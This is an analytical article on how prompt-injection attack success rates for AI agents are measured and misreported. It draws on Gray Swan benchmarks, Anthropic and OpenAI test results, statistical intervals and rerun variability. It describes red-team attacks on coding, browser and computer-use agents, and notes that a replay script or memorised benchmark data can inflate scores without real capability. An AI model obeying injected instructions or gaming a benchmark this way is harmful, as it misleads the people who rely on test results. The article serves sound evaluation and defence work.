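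A competition's success rate depends on who takes part. Every failed attempt by a beginner lowers it, and in this competition a few skilled people accounted for a disproportionate share of the successes. One participant's family of 63 nearly identical injections worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Opus 4.5's 0.5% is therefore the rate for an average attempt by this group, and the best participants may well have succeeded more often.

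Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are in a single turn, because participants knew more than real attackers usually would. This seems right about attackers' knowledge but not about their skill. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate throughout the competition, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas, and a more skilful group could have found successful attacks faster. The rules also excluded attacks spread over several turns of a conversation.

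### Success within k attempts

Gray Swan selects successful attacks from its competitions to make a benchmark, and adds new ones as the competitions continue. Anthropic's September results use a version with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, chosen because they had worked on several models. They give the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts on a scenario succeeds, for k = 1, 10 and 15:

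| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic reports results only for models that the competitions hadn't targeted, because people tailor attacks to the model they are attacking, so targeted models tend to do worse.

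The overall figure was 1.0%, but Fable 5.1's rate within 15 attempts was 4.1% when it operated a graphical interface, as computer-use agents do, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool calling. Only five of 7,124 runs ended in a successful attack, and at least one of those must have been in coding, so the 4.1% comes from four successes at most. These results are good evidence that old attacks rarely work on this model, but the 4.1% could easily have been a few points higher or lower.

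Fable 5.1 didn't answer all the requests itself. When a safety classifier detects a request about hacking or biology, Anthropic's software can pass it to an older model, usually Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in 23% of the benchmark runs and made almost no difference, since the attack success rate was 0.06% for the older model and 0.07% for Fable 5.1. Switching models makes a large difference in some of the tests below.

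The results here are for earlier models than the ones Anthropic and OpenAI released in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card for Anthropic's release, and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) covers GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Why repeated attempts are not independent

It is tempting to calculate the chance of success over many attempts from the rate for one. If each attempt had the same probability p of succeeding, whatever happened in the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

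success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For Opus 5, p is 0.4%, so the formula gives 3.9% for 10 attempts and 5.8% for 15. The reported rates are lower, at 3.6% and 4.8%. Rounding explains only part of the gap, because even if p were 0.35%, the lowest value that rounds to 0.4%, the formula would give 5.1% for 15 attempts.

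The main reason is probably that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If attacks on a model worked 4% of the time in a tenth of the scenarios and never in the rest, the average success rate for one attempt would be 0.4%, as it was for Opus 5. Applying the formula to each scenario separately and averaging the results would then give 3.4% for 10 attempts and 4.6% for 15, which is close to what Gray Swan found.

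An attacker who has failed ten times is probably facing a difficult scenario, so the eleventh attempt is less likely to succeed than the first. But an attacker who learns from failure improves with each attempt, which raises the chance of success. Testers can't know in advance which effect will be larger, so it is safer to measure success within k attempts than to calculate it.

### Counting attempts and counting scenarios

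The difference between the two counts is clearest in Anthropic's coding test, where the attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, the first of Gray Swan's two attackers succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts but broke 31 of the 40 scenarios (78%) at least once. Either percentage could correctly be reported as the success rate, but the first is for an average attempt and the second is for success within 200 attempts.

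The next table gives both counts for both attackers. The models could reason before acting but didn't have probes, Anthropic's term for its detectors of injected instructions.

| Model | First attacker, successful attempts | First attacker, scenarios broken | Stronger attacker, successful attempts | Stronger attacker, scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
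| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

The formula is badly wrong for these results too. With p at 2.68% and k at 200, it predicts that the first attacker would break Opus 5 in 99.6% of scenarios, or practically all 40. The attacker succeeded in only 27 and failed in all 200 attempts on each of the other 13.

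The choice of attacker also changed which model ranked as safer. Opus 5 looked considerably safer than Fable 5.1 against the first attacker but considerably less safe against the stronger one. A customer who chose between them using only the first result would have picked the model that did worse against the stronger attacker.

Whether a safeguard seems to work can also depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. With the probes switched on, the stronger attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 fell from 56.87% to 12.80% of attempts, a large benefit to someone who faces a single attack. But the number of broken scenarios fell only from 38 to 36, so the probes did little to stop an attacker with 200 tries.

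Fable 5.1's results in this test mostly reflect Opus 4.8, which answered 95% of the requests behind the 9.26% attack success rate because the coding scenarios often triggered the classifier for hacking. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered. Against the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests, and no attack succeeded in the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered.

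The combined figure is the right one for customers, who get whichever model the software selects. The zeros are harder to interpret because the classifier determined which requests Fable 5.1 answered, and it may have routed the most dangerous attacks to Opus 4.8. Gray Swan had also trained its attackers on earlier Claude models, possibly including Opus 4.8, which would have made that model an unusually easy target. Fable 5.1 may well be much more robust than the table indicates, but a fair comparison would require testing both models on the same requests.

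### Computer use and browsers

Gray Swan also ran an automated attacker against models operating a graphical interface, with 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. Anthropic reports these results for models that could reason before acting:

| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
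| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4 of 14 | 1.46% | 4 of 14 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.50% | 6 of 14 | 1.93% | 5 of 14 |

The attacker succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1, once in each of two scenarios, and one of those successes was against Opus 4.8, which was running in place of Fable 5.1. Against Opus 5, the attacker succeeded five times, all in one scenario. Fable 5.1 therefore had fewer successful attacks against it, but they were spread over more scenarios. Anthropic considers the difference in successful attempts too small to distinguish from noise, and a difference of one scenario is no more informative.

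The probes helped much less here than in coding, making no difference to the two best models and only a modest one to the others. For Opus 5, reasoning before acting mattered more than the probes. Its rate without probes rose from 0.18% to 3.57% when it had to act without reasoning. In the coding test with the stronger attacker, however, Opus 5 did slightly better without reasoning, while Sonnet 5 did much worse.

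Resistance to attacks on graphical interfaces seems to have improved a great deal during 2026. In February, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time. VentureBeat reports that the success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These percentages match 11 and 8 broken scenarios out of 14. In September, attacks on Fable 5.1 broke two out of 14.

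Some of the improvement could come from changes in the test, but a fall from 11 scenarios to two is probably mostly real. The improvement may not last, because an attacker for graphical interfaces could get better, as the one for coding did. Anthropic reports results for the stronger attacker only in coding, where it raised Opus 5's rate from 2.68% to 90.93%. An equally improved attacker for graphical interfaces could also find many more successful attacks than the current one.

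For browsers, Anthropic uses transferred attacks, which professional red-teamers developed against Claude Opus 4.7 and Anthropic then tried on newer models. The tests covered 110 simulated environments, with ten attempts in each. Anthropic chose environments in which the agent was certain to meet the injection, and a program checked whether the attack had worked. Auto Mode includes the probes.

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Successful attempts, Auto Mode | Scenarios broken, Auto Mode |
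|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% | 1 of 110 |

Anthropic ran this test in Claude Cowork, where the probes are always on, so users never get the version without safeguards. The results without safeguards are still useful for comparing the models themselves, but Fable 5.1's result again includes attempts by Opus 4.8, which stood in for it in 11% of attempts and accounted for 20 of its 29 failures.

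Auto Mode had no failures in 110 scenarios, which is impressive because some of the same attacks worked without it. That result is still statistically consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.7% in similar scenarios. The attacks were also developed on an older model, Opus 4.7, so the result shows that Auto Mode stops attacks found that way, but not that it would stop an attacker who has studied Auto Mode and is trying to get past it.

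### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. The attack success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's corresponding figure for Fable 5.1 was 1.0%, on 1,804 attacks from the same period of 2026.

The two tests are nearly the same, but their sets of attacks differ slightly and the companies ran them under different conditions. OpenAI had its safeguards on, while Anthropic switched off its protections against prompt injection and kept its other classifiers. If OpenAI's safeguards do anything against injections, this difference favours Astra, so it can't explain why Astra's rate was higher than Fable 5.1's. Attackers may also have concentrated on one company's earlier models more than the other's. Still, the gap between 1.0% and 8.5% probably reflects a real difference in how well the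 models resist these attacks. The gap between Astra's 8.5% and Gemini 3.7 Flash's 9.2% is too small to support any ranking.

OpenAI's tests for indirect injection are much harder to compare with Anthropic's. TechRepublic reports average attack success rates of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94% for GPT-5.6 Luna. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives a newer figure, which implies that 2.87% of attacks succeeded. These rates are per attempt, and OpenAI built the environments and chose the attacks.

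GPT-5.6 Sol has a score on both kinds of test, and its results show how much this matters. Its 3.77% is for one attempt and the 4.8% for Opus 5 is for 15, so comparing the two would wrongly suggest that Sol was slightly safer. Fifteen independent attempts at 3.77% each would succeed at least once 44% of the time. On Gray Swan's attacks, where both models' figures are for 15 attempts, Sol's rate was 27.0%, more than five times that of Opus 5.

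## How a test result can mislead

A published attack success rate is usually a single percentage, which can come from many varied scenarios or from a few that the tester repeated many times. Many of the examples below come from Anthropic, partly because it publishes more detail. VentureBeat noted that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8 gave separate results for coding, browsers and other settings, and that other developers did not.

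### No successes in 129 scenarios

The Decoder wrote that Claude Opus 5 "may have solved" browser-based prompt injection after no attack succeeded in Anthropic's July 2026 test of 129 browser scenarios with Auto Mode on. But a model can have a true rate above zero and still get through a test without a failure. If attackers could break a share p of all similar scenarios, the chance that a test of n scenarios would include none of the breakable ones is

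(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true success rate of attacks is 2.3%, the chance of seeing no successes in 129 scenarios is 5%. A higher rate would make that result less likely, so when a test of 129 scenarios records no successes, the upper limit on the true rate is 2.3% at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of scenarios gives nearly the same limit. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require about 3,000 scenarios with no successes.

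This calculation assumes that the 129 scenarios are a fair sample of the ones that matter. They are probably harder than most of what users meet, because each one contained a professionally written attack. They are also not a random sample of real browsing, so the 2.3% applies only to scenarios like those in the test.

Two results for Opus 4.8 show how little difference there can be between no successful attacks and a few. VentureBeat reports that in May no attack on the model succeeded in 129 browser environments, with safeguards on and extended reasoning off. In July, Anthropic reported one success in 1,290 attempts with Auto Mode on. The safeguards may have differed, but the one extra success could also be due to chance.

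A very high success rate from a small sample can also mislead. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) calculates that when an attack works five times out of five, its true success rate could be as low as 48%.

### Many attempts on a few scenarios

Each of the 129 browser scenarios had ten attempts, or 1,290 in total. The ten attempts on a scenario share the same website, user task and attacker goal. If the agent handles that situation well, it will probably resist all ten, so the last nine add little evidence about how it would do elsewhere. Treating all 1,290 attempts as independent trials would wrongly lower the upper limit from 2.3% to 0.23%.

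The problem is worse in Anthropic's test of agents operating a graphical interface, which had 2,800 attempts but only 14 scenarios. In the July results, 15 attempts (0.54%) succeeded against Opus 5 with reasoning on and no added safeguards, and all 15 were in one scenario.

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method whose ranges should contain the true value in 95% of repeated tests. For 15 successes in 2,800 independent attempts, the interval runs from about 0.3% to 0.9%. For one broken scenario out of 14, it runs from about 1% to 31%. The narrow interval would be reasonable for someone who cared only about those 14 scenarios and faced an attacker who never changed. The wide interval is much closer to the real uncertainty about a new scenario.

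D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how badly this mistake distorts results. They studied computer tasks without injections, but tests of injections have the same structure, with repeated runs inside scenarios and scenarios inside applications. They built DigiWorld, a set of 15 simulated phone apps, and used its results to set up a simulation with a known success rate. Intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 17% of the time when they accounted only for variation between reruns. Also accounting for differences in the apps' data and appearance raised this to 56%, and adding differences between scenarios raised it to 95%.

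Their remedy is a hierarchical bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the results the tester already has:

1. Within each app, the program draws scenarios at random from the ones tested, allowing repeats.
2. Within each of those scenarios, it draws from the versions of the environment that the agent faced.
3. Within each version, it draws from the individual runs.
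4. It calculates the average success rate for this new sample.

The confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages from 1,000 rounds of resampling. If all the successes are in one scenario, some rounds will leave that scenario out and others will include it several times, so the interval will be wide, as it should be. The method can't show the uncertainty when there are no successes, because every new sample also has a success rate of zero.

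For single rates, D'Oro and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval. The textbook formula gives a range of zero width when a rate is 0% or 100%, as if the tester were certain. With three runs per task, which they describe as typical for computer-use tests, the textbook interval contained the true rate only 25% of the time, compared with about 95% for Wilson's. With no successes in n trials, the upper end of the Wilson interval is

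3.84 ÷ (n + 3.84)

For 129 scenarios this gives 2.9%. It is higher than 2.3% mainly because a 95% interval normally allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, whereas the earlier calculation put all 5% at the upper end.

None of these formulas properly handles an adaptive attacker, whose chance of success changes between attempts and who may focus on promising scenarios. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* therefore warns that its own intervals have no established guarantee for such attacks. The intervals still give a rough minimum for the uncertainty.

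### When a rerun gives a different answer

Most benchmarks run each pairing of a user task and an attacker goal once. This works well if the agent's behaviour is fixed once it reads the injection, but an agent that reasons at length before acting may decide later, and may decide differently on each run.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, replayed AgentDojo runs up to the step where the agent first read the injection. They let the agent continue from there, usually eight times with extended reasoning off and four times with it on. The agent had seen the same things before each continuation, so any difference between them came from its own random choices.

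They then calculated how much of the variation in outcomes the starting point explained:

share fixed at reading = variance of p ÷ (r × (1 − r))

Here p is the chance that the agent obeys from a given starting point, and r is the average of p over all starting points. The share is 1 if repeated runs from the same starting point always end the same way, and 0 if the agent is equally likely to obey from every starting point. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the share was 0.91 with reasoning off and 0.62 with reasoning on. Turning reasoning on also raised the proportion of starting points from which the agent sometimes obeyed and sometimes refused, from 7% to 28%.

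A single run doesn't reliably show how an agent will behave on an individual task. With reasoning on, two runs from the same starting point agreed in 65–94% of cases, depending on the model and the type of task. With reasoning off, they agreed in 90–99% of cases for most models. But Gemini 2.5 Flash's runs agreed only 77% of the time with reasoning off and 81% with it on, so a tester can't assume that an agent is consistent just because it doesn't reason first.

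More runs make the result more reliable, but the number needed depends on how close the agent's chance of obeying an injection is to 50%. If an agent obeys 70% of the time, the majority of three runs will show it obeying with a probability of 78%, and it takes nine runs to reach 90%. Jia and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B with reasoning on needed 3–11 runs per task to reach 90% in three of AgentDojo's four environments. A model from Nvidia's Nemotron family needed 17.

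The overall attack success rate was much steadier, because chance differences between tasks partly cancel out. Its standard deviation across complete runs of the test was 0.5–3.4 percentage points. One run per task can thus be enough to tell a 10% rate from a 40% rate, but not to detect small improvements. In the travel environment, for example, reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's attack success rate by 4.6 points, but a comparison of single runs would have shown an increase 14% of the time.

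Jia and colleagues recommend running each task several times, reporting how often the agent obeyed the injected instructions on each one, and comparing models or defences from the same starting points. Their exact numbers may not apply to the strongest agents, since they used only AgentDojo and mostly small models. All but one of the models also continued from runs that Qwen3-8B had begun. Repeating runs doesn't make up for having too few scenarios, so a tester with a fixed budget has to divide it between scenarios and reruns. More scenarios are usually better for estimating an overall rate, and more reruns for finding out which tasks are dangerous.

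### A test that changed between July and September

In July, Anthropic reported that an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5 on the benchmark built from Gray Swan's competitions. In September, it reported 4.8% for the same model. The benchmark had grown from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, so the two figures come from different tests.

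Other models' scores suggest that the newer test was harder. Mythos 5 scored 2.6% in July, and Fable 5, the same model with different safeguards, scored 6.5% in September, about 2.5 times as high. Opus 5's score rose by about the same factor. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 20.0% in Anthropic's July test to 27.0% in OpenAI's version of the newer one.

On the September version of the test, the attack success rate fell from 4.8% for Opus 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1. Comparing Fable 5.1's result with Opus 5's July figure, which came from the earlier version, would suggest that the risk had only halved. Anthropic ran the older models on the new version so that the results could be compared, which is the best remedy when a benchmark changes.

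Anthropic's other tests also gave different results in July and September. The first row of each group in this table gives either the chance that an attack succeeds within 15 attempts or the share of single attempts that succeeded. None of the models in the table has added protection against injections. The models could reason before acting in all the July tests and in September's coding and computer-use tests.

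| Test | Model | July | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition attacks, within 15 attempts | Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| | Mythos 5 (July), Fable 5 (September) | 2.6% | 6.5% |
| Coding, single attempts | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 2.68% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.30% |
| | Mythos 5 (July), Fable 5 (September) | 0.45% | 9.70% |
| Computer use, single attempts | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.18% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 2.25% |
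| | Mythos 5 (July), Fable 5 (September) | 0.82% | 2.50% |
| Browser, single attempts | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 2.09% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0.28% |
| | Mythos 5 (July), Fable 5 (September) | 29.7% | 6.04% |

The browser test seems to have become easier, or at least different. Attackers succeeded against Mythos 5 in 71 scenarios in July and against Fable 5 in 18 in September. The test shrank from 129 scenarios to 110, but that can't explain the whole drop, because removing 19 scenarios that Mythos 5 had failed would still have left 52. Something else probably changed too, such as the attacks or the safeguards. Comparing Mythos 5's 29.7% with Fable 5.1's 2.64% in September would therefore greatly exaggerate the newer model's progress.

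The order of information in the model's context can affect the results even when the tasks and attacks stay the same. Jia and colleagues moved the description of the agent's tools from the start of the context to after the latest observation. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the attack success rate for Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell from 48% to 29%. Two research groups could therefore get different rates for the same model and injections because their programs arrange the context differently.

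### Which model answered, and with which settings

The coding results in the table probably have another explanation. Sonnet 5's rate hardly changed, so the test had probably not become harder. But Fable 5's rate was 9.70%, more than 20 times Mythos 5's rate of 0.45%.

The likely cause is that Opus 4.8 answered most of the coding requests meant for Fable 5, as it did for Fable 5.1. In July, Opus 4.8's attack success rate in this test was 7.03%, much closer to Fable 5's rate than to Mythos 5's. Opus 5 can also fall back to Opus 4.8, which may explain why Opus 5's rate rose from 0.56% to 2.68%.

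A rate that includes a fallback model's results misleads readers who attribute it solely to the model named in the table. The best remedy is to report separate results for each model, as Anthropic did for Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8.

The reasoning setting can matter just as much, and its effect isn't consistent. For Opus 4.8 in July, turning reasoning off raised the attack success rate in coding from 7.03% to 17.44%, but lowered it in browsers from 31.5% to 17.8%. Jia and colleagues found that the effect also varied between models, with reasoning lowering the rate for Qwen3-8B from 42% to 32% but raising it for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 62% to 80%. If some runs have the wrong setting, the tester can't tell from that alone whether the mistake made the model look safer or less safe.

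In July, attacks on Opus 5 in computer-use tests succeeded more often with reasoning (0.54%) than without (0.39%), but in September they succeeded less often with reasoning (0.18%) than without (3.57%). The July difference was only four successes, all from a single scenario, and means very little. The September difference is larger but rests on only 14 scenarios. A different attacker, a different setting or chance could have caused the reversal, and it's impossible to tell which from the rates alone. Recording the model and settings for every run at least lets a tester find errors in them and repeat the affected runs.

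A comparison can also be unfair if some of the models were in the competition that supplied the attacks, which puts them at a disadvantage. Anthropic's July chart included one such model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a note that its results were "not directly comparable". By September, the company had left such models out, which is safer because charts are often shared without their notes.

The July comparison was also unequal in a way that worked against Anthropic. Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards but reached other companies' models through their public services, which may have had some. The best of those models, Meta's Muse Spark, had an attack success rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts, compared with 2.0% for Opus 5. Safeguards would normally lower a competitor's rate, so they are unlikely to explain the gap.

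### Replaying clicks without looking at the screen

An agent can also get a good score without doing what the test is meant to measure. D'Oro and colleagues recorded the clicks and keystrokes from a leading model's successful runs and wrote a script of about one megabyte that replayed them without using any input from the screen.

| Benchmark | Leading model | Replay script |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 70.6% | 71.1% |
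| MobileWorld, 96 tasks | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | 45.7% | 6.9% |

Claude Opus 4.6 produced the recordings for OSWorld and DigiWorld, and Gemini 3 Pro produced those for MobileWorld. The researchers used 96 of MobileWorld's 201 tasks, leaving out those that were broken or that their own systems couldn't run reliably.

OSWorld and MobileWorld start each task from the same state every time, so clicks that worked once will usually work again. The script can beat the model it copied because it needs only one success to copy. If the model completes task i with probability pᵢ and the researchers record k attempts, the script's expected success rate is the earlier formula for success within k attempts, averaged over all tasks:

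1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

If a model completes a task half the time, a script that repeats a successful recorded attempt has a 97% chance of finding one among five recordings. D'Oro and colleagues therefore object to reporting a computer-use agent's performance as the share of tasks it completes at least once in k attempts. A user wants the first attempt to succeed, and a failed attempt may already have changed their files. The objection doesn't apply to attacks, because an attacker may need only one success.

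A model could accidentally gain an advantage similar to the replay script's if its training data included the benchmark's tasks or recordings of solutions. Its score would then partly measure memorisation, and in a prompt-injection test it could look safer than it is. The replay script would have an attack success rate of zero because it never reads the injected instructions, and it would still complete about 71% of OSWorld's user tasks as long as the injections didn't move any buttons. An agent that had memorised part of a task might similarly skip some of the pages where a real user's agent would encounter an injection.

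The remedy is to vary the environment between runs. DigiWorld has 387 scenarios and changes the data in each app, its visual style and the agent's starting screen, with about ten versions of each. With these changes, the replay script worked only on simple jobs such as opening the contacts list, where the button is always in the same place. Changing just one of these features typically shifted a model's success rate by 9–21 percentage points, which a fixed test would not reveal.

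Varying the test environment at random can produce combinations that make a task impossible, such as a payment larger than the account balance, or that leave it already finished. DigiWorld checks for both problems automatically. It has more than 3.2 million valid combinations, far too many to run, so D'Oro and colleagues tested a sample. Comparisons can still be fair when the environment varies, because a tester can use a saved seed to give every defence the same set of versions, and can use the same version for a task's clean and attacked runs.

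### Benchmark tasks and real applications

Even a varied test may contain tasks unlike those people give to AI systems. *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven standard laboratory tasks, mostly text classification and short writing, with 30 real applications. The researchers drew the applications at random from more than 200 that people had built on ChatGPT, ranging from a maths tutor to a virtual girlfriend. They ran each application's system prompt on other models.

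Each task faced 185 injected requests, and each request came in 21 different wordings:

37 tasks × 185 requests × 21 wordings = 143,745 queries

On Llama 3, a small open model from Meta, the average attack success rate was 32.04% for the real applications and 11.86% for the laboratory tasks. The most vulnerable application had a rate of 65.95%. The real applications also did worse on Mixtral and GPT-4o-mini, the other two main models.

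Cui and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each task allows. A system prompt for a general assistant places few limits on what users may ask, so an injected request can pass for another request from the user. Labelling a review as positive or negative leaves less room for anything else. This fits Ma and colleagues' finding that agents are easier to hijack when the user leaves more decisions to the content.

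The choice of attacker goals also affected attack success rates. On Llama 3, requests for harmless content succeeded 48.44% of the time, compared with 13.29% for requests that broke the model's usage rules. A benchmark made up mostly of openly harmful goals may therefore largely measure how well the model was trained to refuse them.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the 143,745 queries cover only seven laboratory tasks, with one user input for each. The study also tested chat applications on older models, and counted an attack as successful if the model produced relevant text without refusing. It therefore gives no estimate of how much OSWorld or AgentDojo might understate the risk to a current computer-use agent. Cui and colleagues propose making the standard benchmarks more realistic by adding real applications and a wider range of attacker goals.
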